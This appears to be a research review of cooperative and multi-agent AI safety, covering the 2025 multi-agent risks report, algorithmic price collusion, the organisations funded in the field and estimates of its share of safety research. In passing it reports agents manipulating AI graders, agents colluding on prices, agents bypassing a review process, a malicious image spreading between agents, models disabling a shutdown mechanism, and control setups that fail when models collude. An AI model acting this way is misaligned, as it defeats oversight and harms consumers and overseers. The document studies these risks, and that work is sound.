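The example about news stories comes from an experiment by Hammond and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article several times in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and answered the questions using the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to less than 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. If every rewrite had the same effect, each lost about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers, which a developer testing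 a single rewrite might well accept. The score doesn't distinguish false statements from missing facts, though, and a humorous version for teenagers may simply leave out a date.

In another of their experiments, a model trained on documents about manipulating AI graders sometimes tried to manipulate the grader when it expected an AI to score its work, but never when it expected a human to.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that many agents run on a few underlying models, so a single flaw can affect thousands of products at once. Harmful content can also spread quickly between agents. They cite a study of up to a million simulated agents in which one malicious image spread through routine exchanges. The number of steps it needed to spread through the network grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles at every step, it reaches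 a million in twenty steps.

The evidence is weakest for emergent agency. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it speculative and knew of no example among advanced agents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may be an example, but many agents that each had the same goal could have carried it out without the group having a goal of its own.

### Sellers that stop competing

The standard example of collusion is an agreement to keep prices high. Suppose two petrol stations together sell 100 litres an hour for ten hours a day, and drivers always choose the cheaper one. The table shows each station's hourly earnings, with the first station's listed first.

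| | Second station adds 16 cents a litre | Second station adds 10 cents a litre |
|---|---|---|
| First station adds 16 cents a litre | €8, €8 | €0, €10 |
| First station adds 10 cents a litre | €10, €0 | €5, €5 |

This is a social dilemma for the stations, but the drivers are better off if both defect. When both stations charge the higher price, each earns €30 a day more and the drivers pay €60 more.

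Fast pricing software can keep prices high without communication between the stations. If the second station doesn't notice a price cut until the next morning, the first earns €100 that day instead of the €80 it would earn without the cut. But if the second station's software matches the cut after an hour, the first earns €10 in that hour and €5 in each of the other nine, or €55 in total. Matching a rival's price cuts can therefore leave neither station with a reason to cut its price, even though it looks like vigorous competition.

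Some evidence of this comes from Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing software in 2017. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, Assad and colleagues found that the software raised margins by 9 percent at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because a program that merely set better prices should have helped a station that used it alone. But the researchers had to infer from pricing changes which stations used the software, so the result depends on those inferences being right.

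High prices can also have other causes. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until they listed a biology textbook for $24 million, a price too high to benefit either seller.

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know which programs are setting the prices. By 2020, simple reinforcement learners had learned to keep prices high in simulated markets. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran similar experiments with pricing agents based on language models. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices. The risk of a price war appeared to be one reason the agents didn't undercut each other.

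This would make the law hard to enforce. A company could end up with collusive prices after telling its agent only to maximise long-term profit, and investigators would find no messages between the sellers. But the experiments involved few sellers and models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about larger markets or current models. Hammond and colleagues report that making sellers choose from more widely spaced prices can obstruct collusion.

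### What changed after 2020

The table compares how the two documents treat their main subjects.

| Subject | 2020 agenda | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Part of understanding and communication | A risk factor |
| Commitment | One of four groups of capabilities | A risk factor, with more attention to threats and mistaken commitments |
| Collusion | Part of the section on downsides | One of three kinds of failure |
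| Networks and unstable dynamics | No section | Two risk factors |
| Selection pressures | Remarks on how competition teaches skills | A risk factor |
| Emergent agency | No section | A risk factor |
| Security | Hardware and cryptography as aids to commitment | A risk factor |
| Institutions | One of four groups of capabilities | A few research directions and a discussion of governance |
| Tools for human cooperation | A central goal | Brief mentions |

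Dafoe and colleagues devoted about three of the 2020 agenda's 33 pages to the downsides of cooperation. Hammond and colleagues say their 2025 report differs from earlier agendas in discussing collusion, but this gives the 2020 agenda too little credit. Dafoe and colleagues included a subsection on exclusion and collusion, and warned that pricing algorithms might collude even without explicit communication.

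According to the same section, cooperation often depends on coercion and competition. For example, people keep contracts partly because they would be punished for breaking them, and groups may learn to cooperate because they have rivals. It may therefore be hard to train agents to cooperate without also making them better at coercion.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesised that widespread cooperative skill does more good than harm. They argued that, historically, larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. This is better evidence that cooperation succeeds than that it benefits everyone, because a large state may have grown by conquering its neighbours.

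The main question in 2020 was how to give agents the ability to cooperate, while in 2025 it was how groups of agents might cause harm, including by cooperating well. Such cooperation is a concern partly because many proposals for making advanced AI safe have one system check or compete with another, and these safeguards fail if the two cooperate.

The two documents differ partly because the 2020 agenda proposed a field of research, while the 2025 report catalogues risks and acknowledges that it almost entirely leaves out the benefits of multi-agent systems. The report still recommends training agents to be cooperative and finding ways for them to make credible commitments, so the change in emphasis isn't a rejection of cooperation.

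The loss of interest in tools for human cooperation is harder to explain by purpose alone. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that AI would help governments prepare for pandemics, for instance by making it easier to agree on how to divide the cost fairly. Hammond and colleagues mention AI mediators and platforms for public input, but mostly discuss agents that act for people. Researchers continued to build tools for human cooperation, such as the Habermas Machine, but this group now gave them little space when describing its subject.

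### Problems with the classification

Hammond and colleagues say that the seven factors overlap and may not be complete. This does little harm in a survey, but it makes the list unsuitable for counting incidents. Their table of case studies assigns most cases to several categories. The factors also differ in kind, since private information is a condition, emergent agency is an outcome, and security is a field of research.

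Strangely, the definition of conflict excludes one-sided exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection counts as conflict because both players would do better by cooperating. But if Row defects while Column cooperates, the outcome doesn't count, because Column can't do better without making Row worse off. A successful threat that only transfers money from the victim to the extortionist doesn't count either, although the report lists extortion as an instance of conflict.

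Cooperation between agents counts as collusion only if people don't want it, and people may disagree about that. Agents can also collude without meaning any harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with separate tasks often did each other favours that bypassed a review process, sometimes at the expense of others.

Some of the case studies also need checking against their sources. The report says that Claude agents in the donor game maintained cooperation of around 80 to 90 percent across generations. This is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which cooperation took hold in only three of five runs.

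The classification doesn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity, though a policymaker would also want that information. Hammond and colleagues say that most of the risks had not yet emerged, and they present better evaluation as the way to find out which are most likely or most serious.

### What came of the recommendations

Their first recommendation was to test agents in groups, because developers mostly tested each system alone. This would sometimes mean including competitors' agents, which developers may be reluctant to do for commercial reasons. Hammond and colleagues suggested that governments' AI safety institutes could help arrange such tests. They also called for secure ways for agents to communicate, and for collaboration with fields such as finance that already deal with interacting algorithms. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply.

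Other researchers have adopted parts of the classification. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats multi-agent risks as a separate category and cites the seven factors, though it describes the category mainly through five problems, including collusion, cascading failures and information leaks. This suggests that the report influenced how researchers classify tests, but not that developers now run those tests before releasing an agent.

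The most ambitious proposal to draw on the report came from Google DeepMind in December 2025. Two of its five authors, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, had also worked on the report. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of more limited agents, which it calls patchwork AGI. For instance, one agent could produce a financial report by asking a second to find the news, a third to extract figures from company filings and a fourth to analyse them, even if none of the four could do the whole job alone.

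They expect this mainly for economic reasons. The most advanced model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies will use cheaper specialists and software that directs work to them. The network could become generally capable without anyone noticing, perhaps suddenly, when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

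The proposal has four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade, safeguards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be separate from the open internet and the ordinary financial system, and people would check agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. The idea builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies agent markets by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy.

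The protection depends on the layers failing for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each of the four layers stops 90 percent of harmful actions and they fail independently, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past them all. If they all miss the same actions, perhaps because they rely on the same model, one in ten gets through. Separation also makes agents less useful, because their value lies largely in what they can do in the outside world, and waiting for human approval removes much of the advantage of their speed.

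Part of the case for patchwork AGI has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours. By May 2026, METR estimated that one model could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours. If individual agents keep improving this quickly, one may become generally capable before any network does. The economic argument would still apply, because even a company with access to such an agent would have reason to give routine work to cheaper ones.

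## Which organisations were founded to do this work, and how did they fare?

On 4 May 2021, less than five months after the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda appeared, Dafoe and others announced a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, in their commentary in *Nature*. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, pledged $15 million to it. ARCHES did not lead to a foundation. Krueger stayed in academia, and Critch started a company.

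### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation aims to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. By this it means the skills needed for cooperation between people, machines and organisations, though it accepts that researchers have yet to define them fully. It judges projects by how important they are, how likely they are to make progress, and whether they would happen without its money. An important result that several research groups are already competing to reach would do badly on the last test.

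The foundation also wants to favour skills that help people cooperate over skills equally useful for deception or threats. To that end, it gave a grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, whose project aims to find practical ways to measure how good AI systems are at coercion.

The first grants went to established specialists. Christian Schroeder de Witt received $200,000 to work on multi-agent learning in Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford, and a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University received $500,000. Later grants covered a wider range of subjects. For example, Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard received $213,707 for a 2024–2027 project on using AI in negotiations during humanitarian crises.

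The foundation also runs summer schools to bring new people into the field, and supports early-career researchers through two outside training programmes, PIBBSS and MATS. Its PhD fellows for 2025 include Daphne Cornelisse of New York University, who builds human-like agents for other researchers to test systems against. Its staff also do research. Lewis Hammond, its research director, led the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, and Chandler Smith, a research analyst, was first author on the paper about the Concordia contest.

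The organisation is still small, with eleven staff listed on its website. In September 2026, more than five years after its launch, it announced its first chief executive. In the same few weeks it published a memo on thresholds for governing multi-agent systems and an article on lessons from recent multi-agent safety incidents, so it now works on policy as well as research.

Its largest call for proposals came in June 2026. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the size of the project. The whole fund would pay for ten of the largest grants or 33 of the smaller ones. Applications closed in August, and the organisers expected to name the winners in the autumn. There are four priorities:

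- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that cross several organisations;
- the science of agent networks, including how groups acquire new abilities and how they fail;
- stress tests of the systems that give agents identities, reputations and ways to make commitments;
- methods for monitoring large populations of agents and limiting the harm they do together.

The foundation's mission statement has hardly changed since 2021, but this list, like the 2025 report, focuses on preventing harm. The first and third priorities clearly trace back to the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda. The fourth is closer to what Critch and Krueger called control.

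The call focuses on agents that serve different principals. According to the announcement, most existing multi-agent systems still have a single principal, and companies will solve some of the new problems for commercial reasons. The foundation wants to fund work on the problems that companies will neglect. This is a sensible use of charitable money, but the foundation has to predict what companies will do. Identity systems for agents, for instance, are already a commercial product, so a grant to improve them might pay for work that would have happened anyway. A grant to attack these systems and publish their weaknesses is less likely to duplicate commercial work, because their makers have less reason to do that themselves.

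### A laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

The $500,000 grant helped to establish the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), and the Center for Emerging Risk Research provided another $3 million directly. Vincent Conitzer moved from Duke University to Carnegie Mellon to lead the lab.

FOCAL aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, with an emphasis on cooperation. Conitzer explains why in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Engineers tend to model artificial agents on people, but they can also build fundamentally different ones, which may avoid some of the tragedies that befall human players. For example, an agent may have exact copies or let others read its code. Such agents also make researchers' familiar ideas about rational choice, and even about how to form beliefs, less reliable.

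The foundation's records list FOCAL's grant as running from 2021 to 2025. The laboratory was still publishing in 2026, and had added experiments on language models to its theoretical work. *CoopEval*'s first author, Emanuel Tewolde, is a doctoral student there, and *The Memory Curse*, by Liu and colleagues, has three FOCAL researchers among its ten authors. Of the organisations founded after 2020, FOCAL has probably kept closest to its original purpose. That is easier for a university laboratory with several years of funding than for a company that has to find customers.

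### From a video game to healthcare

Critch founded Encultured AI with Nick Hay and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and by spring 2022 was working there full time as chief executive. Encultured AI was a for-profit start-up that planned to build an online video game as a platform for AI safety experiments. People would play for fun, and developers could send in experimental AI agents to join them. If an agent spoiled the game, by wrecking what players had built or by changing the culture in ways they disliked, its developers would know it was not ready to act on its own in the real world.

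This would have provided a large mixed group of people and machines who were strangers to one another, which most later experiments lack. But an agent's failure would have been more informative than its success, since an agent might behave well only because it recognised the test. The company also had to make a game that could compete with games whose makers had no other goal.

By 2024 Encultured had moved into medicine, under the name HealthcareAgents. Critch gave his reasons that year in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He had concluded around 2016 that dangers involving many powerful AI systems were more neglected than those involving one. He first approached them through the theory of programs that read each other's code, then through game environments in which some characters take care of others, and finally through business. He regrets taking most of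 the years from 2012 to 2021 to see that a company that grows by helping people could change an industry.

Critch divides industries into a machine economy, made up of those needed to build and maintain machines (such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight), and a human economy, made up of those that serve people but not machines (such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment). He fears that the machine economy will grow until it no longer needs the human economy. He proposes making the human economy rich enough to defend itself, because companies that earn their money by looking after people have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive.

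He prefers healthcare to other human industries partly because it forces developers to deal with consent and personal autonomy. He also thinks it is less likely to alarm rival countries. If China developed much better AI for education or entertainment, Americans might worry about propaganda, but they would find better Chinese hospitals less threatening.

The essay also explains why AI systems that obey their owners would let everybody die, which the production web story did not. Critch argues that some owners would accept that outcome. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate an economy that is replacing humanity, out of selfishness, dislike of the human race or a belief that machines are our rightful successors. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which are not a representative survey. Even if the estimate is right, that minority would still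 have to prevail over the 90 percent or more who want to live.

Healthcare has a further weakness as a remedy. Critch defines the human economy by whom it serves, not by who works in it. An AI company could give patients excellent care while replacing their doctors and nurses, so people would remain customers but not workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that this would preserve only part of what protects us.

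Encultured AI's products so far are modest. Through a waiting-list form, the company offers patients help in dealing with the medical system and offers clinicians support, mostly in the United States, under several trial brand names. Encultured has survived, but it no longer does the research it was founded to do.

### Groups concerned with people who share a system

Several small nonprofits worked on the problem in the other half of ARCHES, where one AI system has to serve many people. None needed ARCHES as a starting point, because their founders came mostly from work on democracy, digital rights and online platform design.

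Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang presented the Collective Intelligence Project in early 2023 as a way to give the public more influence over new technologies. It soon partnered with large AI companies, including Anthropic, with which it ran the experiment on a public constitution. Huang later joined Anthropic. Her move illustrates a difficulty for small organisations of this kind, which can lose their most experienced people to the companies they hope to influence.

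The AI Objectives Institute lost its founder early, when Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist known for his work on internet privacy, died in September 2022. His colleagues carried on and developed *Talk to the City*, a program that uses language models to summarise what large numbers of people say in public consultations. Deger Turan, who led the institute after Eckersley, left in 2024 to run Metaculus, a forecasting site.

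Joe Edelman, Ellie Hain and Oliver Klingefjord founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, which tries to find out what people value beneath their stated opinions. OpenAI supported its early work through a 2023 programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with public input. OpenAI then set up a small team to continue this research, so an outside group that succeeds with such a grant may find that its sponsor takes over the subject.

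### Newer and older relatives

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, launched Softmax in 2025 with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. The company trains agents by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds and hopes they will come to care about their group, roughly as cells serve a body. This revives the older question of how agents learn to cooperate and a worry from ARCHES, since agents loyal to their group will protect people only if they count people as members.

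The Center on Long-Term Risk began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in 2020. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the center's agenda on cooperation and conflict, now makes grants for the successor to the Center for Emerging Risk Research and is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Google DeepMind has produced much of the research, including Melting Pot and Concordia. Governments have been less prominent. One exception is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding agency and a partner in the 2026 call for proposals.

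### Where the authors of 2020 went

Dafoe left Oxford for DeepMind, where he works more broadly on the safety and governance of advanced AI. He remains a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo advise the foundation, whose website lists both as Google DeepMind staff. Hughes went on to study the donor game. Leibo has probably stayed closest to the 2020 agenda, with work on test environments, social norms and agent markets. Thore Graepel, another co-author of the agenda, is also at Google DeepMind and has become a trustee.

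Krueger moved from Montreal to the University of Cambridge and later returned to Montreal as a professor. After co-writing *Gradual Disempowerment*, he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. He now spends part of his time trying to slow the development of the technology that ARCHES was meant to make safer.

In 2024 Critch still spent one to one and a half days a week on the problem of controlling advanced AI, through his post at Berkeley and as a volunteer for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds nonprofits and companies. He considered the control problem more urgent than the dangers of a fully automated economy, but much less neglected than when he began working on it.

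### A small circle of donors

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, founded in 2019, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures. It had about $200 million in assets in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism website. Its pledges to the Cooperative AI Foundation and FOCAL totalled 9 percent of that amount.

FOCAL's founding donors were the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which had also endowed the foundation. The Center, now called Macroscopic Ventures, also supports the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 to reduce the risks of conflict and of malicious uses of AI and to improve the welfare of AI systems. It puts its capacity at up to $100 million a year, including investments and animal welfare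 funding.

One committed donor allowed the field to start quickly, without having to persuade public funding agencies that the subject mattered. It also left the field vulnerable if that donor, based in Switzerland, changed its mind. The 2026 fund reduces this dependence, but its backers include both Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Two of the foundation's six trustees and three of its seven advisers work for Google DeepMind. They include some of the best-qualified people in the field, but they help to choose research that may reveal faults in their employer's products.

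The donors also have investments in common. Macroscopic bought shares in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Tallinn led the first, in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also took part in it. If AI companies collapsed in value, several of the field's main supporters could therefore have less to give at the same time.

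## How much AI safety research and money went to multi-agent problems?

Dafoe and colleagues counted citations and found that machine learning research focused more on games of pure conflict than economics did. Their count is a baseline for how researchers had divided their attention among kinds of games by 2020, but not for how much attention multi-agent problems got. All those citations could have gone to social dilemmas instead of chess, and researchers could still have published very little on either. The count also doesn't separate safety research from other research, and it gives a paper that mentions a Go program only as an example of successful training the same weight as a paper about Go.

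### Critch's forecasts

Critch's post of November 2020 provides a different sort of baseline. He scored ten areas of AI research out of ten on how much they help to prevent human extinction, and on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. These are five of the ten areas.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
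|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability for the effects of machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The forecasts for preference learning and interpretability look accurate so far. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, the main form of preference learning for language models, and 19 were about interpretability.

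The forecast for multi-agent reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Critch expected the field to keep growing because agents that train against one another set each other steadily harder problems. Much of the growth since then has been in language-model agents instead. If the forecast is about getting many AI systems to work together by any method, it is on track, since companies now do this for commercial reasons. But this growth doesn't imply progress on safety. Critch rated the area's helpfulness at only 2 because he thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people.

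Computational social choice has attracted more work since theorists began applying voting rules to preference training, so a score of 4 in 2030 is plausible. It is too early to say whether Critch's score of 5 for accountability is right. Lawmakers have put new duties on AI developers, but he was scoring technical research, and counts of technical safety research mostly leave out law and policy.

His highest forecast, 7, was for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide. This field overlaps with the theory of program equilibrium. He estimated that one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, produced half of the world's progress in agent foundations. Delaney and colleagues report that the institute has since moved away from the subject, which makes continued neglect more likely.

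Counting papers can't fully settle any of these forecasts, because Critch scored neglect relative to how much work he thought an area deserved. For example, he scored research on how people and robots interact 5, 4 and 3, but said the scores would have been 4, 3 and 2 if he had judged by size alone.

### Counting papers

None of the 80 company papers was mainly about multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues warn that this understates what the companies were doing, and their method explains why. They looked through the three companies' websites, then searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the companies and whose title contained certain safety-related words. They put each paper in a single category. DeepMind published *Melting Pot 2.0* in this period, but its title has none of the search words.

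They cite four relevant publications by DeepMind staff dated 2022 or 2023, including that one. Adding all four would raise the multi-agent share from zero to 4 out of 84, or about 5 percent. But it would be unfair to relax the rules for only one category. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post about the count, *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the count missed about half of the company's interpretability research from the period. If the missing papers were added to every category, the multi-agent share would probably be below 5 percent.

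Three of the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety. Of those safety papers, 45 (1.9 percent) were classified as multi-agent safety, compared with 28 percent as interpretability. Forty-five is a lot by the standards of 2020, since the same conferences accepted only 66 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2021.

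This count leaves out reports, workshop papers and preprints, so it misses the 2025 report on multi-agent risks. It also leaves out papers from other conferences, such as Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 outline of the foundations of cooperative AI, which appeared at AAAI.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also includes preprints and blog posts. It sorts a year's work into research agendas and estimates the staff for many of them in full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one. It lists six agendas under the heading "Multi-agent first".

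| Agenda | Subject | Outputs listed | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI systems to human practices and institutions | 8 | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Taking rules for AI systems from civic principles | 8 | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game theory for interacting AI systems | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Tests and audits of interacting AI systems | 12 | 10–15 |
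| Aligned to who? | Serving people with different values | 9 | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | Treating markets, cultures and other larger systems as things to align | 13 | 5–10 |

The review lists about 770 outputs across all its agendas. The six multi-agent agendas have 62 of them (8 percent), and the two about multiple AIs have 24 (3 percent). Interpretability again accounts for about a quarter.

These figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says its reviewers aren't specialists in most of the subjects. At least three works, including the paper on patchwork AGI, appear under two of the six agendas. In a comment on another copy of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a reader complained that three outputs attributed to the reader's own group had titles that matched no real paper or post. A few such errors would hardly change a share of 3 or 8 percent,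 but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

### What should count?

The choice between 3 and 8 percent depends on the definition of multi-agent safety. One output listed under the social contract is about designing AI agents to obey human laws. A strict count would exclude it because that problem would exist even with only one such agent.

Dafoe and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They recommended a technically precise definition so that "Cooperative AI" wouldn't become a vague label for everything good. Under their distinction between vertical and horizontal problems, most alignment research falls outside the field, while helping people with different values to share a machine falls inside. But they also included tools for human cooperation, such as language translation and software for working together, which taken literally would include much of the software industry.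 They answered that a research field is a bet on which conversations will be productive, not a set of papers that meet a definition. That is a reasonable way to found a field, but it provides no criterion for deciding what to count.

Papers can also end up under the wrong heading. Arb Research puts a study of language-model agents in social dilemmas under capability evaluations, and one on scheming between language models under scheming. A game in which agents deceive one another is under deception. Counting these three as multi-agent work would raise the strict share only from 3.1 to 3.5 percent. Conversely, the heading for tools to align multiple AIs includes a set of decision-theory questions that researchers can put to one model at a time.

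A bigger choice is whether to count safety methods that use several AI systems to serve one owner. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides so a person can judge between them. In control research, a trusted model often checks the work of another model that may be trying to cause harm. These two agendas have 28 outputs together. Both methods depend on the systems not colluding, which is a multi-agent problem, but the researchers mostly aim to supervise a single powerful model.

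The table shows how the share grows as the definition widens. The third and fourth rows use Arb Research's list for 2025.

| What counts | Estimated share of AI safety research |
|---|---|
| Only research on safety among several principals | Between almost nothing and 4% |
| Research on interacting AI systems, whoever owns them | 0 to 5%, and most likely 2 or 3% |
| All six "Multi-agent first" agendas | About 8% |
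| Those six plus debate and control | About 12% |
| All engineering of multi-agent language-model systems as well | Unknown, but probably much larger |

The first row is the least certain, although it is closest to the work proposed in the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda. None of these sources gives a separate count of research on several principals. The upper limit includes all 33 outputs from three agendas, one on people with different values and two on multiple AIs. Many of those outputs involve agents with the same owner or no owner, so the real figure is probably well below 4 percent.

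The last row is uncertain for a different reason. Engineers who build orchestrator-and-worker systems have to stop the agents from interfering with each other, and some of that work makes the systems safer, but nobody has published a total and much of the work never becomes a paper.

The multi-agent share of safety research depends as much on the definition of safety as on the definition of multi-agent. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Delaney and colleagues count only 80 safety papers, partly because they cover different years and institutions, but also because they define safety more narrowly. Ten multi-agent papers would be 12.5 percent of the 80 papers and 0.8 percent of the 1,178.

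### Staff

Arb Research's estimates for the six multi-agent agendas total 40 to 65 full-time staff, including 20 to 25 on the two about multiple AIs. Another agenda in the review, testing whether models understand their own situation, has about as many staff as all six combined, at 30 to 70. Capability evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour each have more than 100.

The largest group, with more than 500 people, works on what the review calls iterative alignment, repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its outputs to improve its behaviour. If the comparison included only those three agendas, the six multi-agent agendas would have at most about 8 percent of the staff, and the two on multiple AIs about 3 percent. Including the dozens of other agendas would lower both figures. However, most of the 500 work on the teams that turn a trained model into a product. Anyone who considers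 that ordinary product development would exclude them, which would raise the multi-agent share.

An exact share is impossible to calculate because some agendas, including debate and agent foundations, have no staff estimate. The multi-agent estimates may also count some people more than once. Critch, for example, is named under three of the six agendas, although his main job is at a healthcare company.

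These figures are also too coarse to show whether the field is growing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put evaluations at "100+", and the next edition gave the same figure for capability evaluations, but the number could have doubled without changing the entry.

### Money

The 2025 review names the funders of each agenda but not the amounts. It lists DeepMind under four of the six multi-agent agendas, and the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund under three each. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most prominent philanthropic funder of technical safety research, but the review lists it under only one of the six, the tools for aligning multiple AIs. Of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, 120 thank Coefficient Giving for support, about ten times as many as thank any other philanthropic funder.

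Its 2025 call for technical safety proposals offered $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of $1.9 million each. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 joint call offered $10 million for multi-agent safety alone. By that standard, multi-agent safety is no longer badly funded, though one large call is little evidence of how well it was funded in earlier years.

The money clearly set aside for the field since 2021 comes to about $28 million: the $15 million pledged to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the $3 million given directly to the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and the 2026 fund. That averages a little over $5 million a year, or less if the foundation is paying part of the 2026 fund out of its original pledge. A generous estimate for 2025 would be about $35 million, which includes all of the roughly $30 million that Macroscopic Ventures gave that year. The true figure is lower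 because those grants also covered other subjects.

These figures exclude university salaries, government research grants and the companies' own spending, which could be larger than all the donations. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies, but doesn't say how many of them work on multi-agent problems. It also reports that DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, not counting most of the computing for its Gemini models. If 1 percent of that went to multi-agent safety research, the £13 million would be more than twice what donors have clearly set aside for the field in an average year.

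## Why did the work stay smaller than single-agent alignment?

Many people who worry about extinction from AI choose to work on single-agent alignment because they think it has to come first. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued that progress in alignment does little to prevent extinction and leaves society less time to prepare. The comments on that post, and on the production web story he published four months later, show where the two sides disagreed.

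### Does alignment come first?

In the comments, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the training of AI systems on human preferences, gave the standard argument for alignment. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than people. Developers can reduce this danger if they can control what their systems are trying to do.

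Christiano expected existing institutions to handle much of the rest. Companies and governments could use aligned AI as they use other tools, and AI systems representing individuals could deal with each other in markets and democracies. He agreed that laws and institutions would need to improve, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them.

Critch thought that companies would pay for alignment anyway, because they need products that do what customers want. Extra progress on alignment would mainly lead companies to release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. As in ARCHES, Critch expected aligned systems to spread quickly. Before anyone had worked out rules for so many users and systems, events would be moving too fast for people to monitor.

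Part of this dispute is about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch treats reliability as practically the only factor, while Christiano thinks companies weigh it against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a system scores 70 for reliability and 50 for speed, and both scores rise by 5 points a year. Now suppose extra research makes reliability rise by 10 points a year instead.

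| The company releases the system when | Without extra research | With extra research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 85 | After 3 years, with reliability 85 | After 18 months, with reliability 85 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 150 | After 3 years, with reliability 85 | After 2 years, with reliability 90 |

The research speeds up release in both cases, but makes the released product more reliable only under Christiano's rule. His rule seems closer to what companies have done since, because they have sold chatbots that are useful but often make mistakes.

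Critch was right that companies would pay for alignment. Improving human feedback was the largest category in the count of safety papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. But the spending hasn't solved alignment, as the models that disabled a shutdown mechanism illustrate. The commenter Nisan had warned that a product could pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits without being aligned well enough to prevent a catastrophe.

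### Could aligned AI solve the other problems for us?

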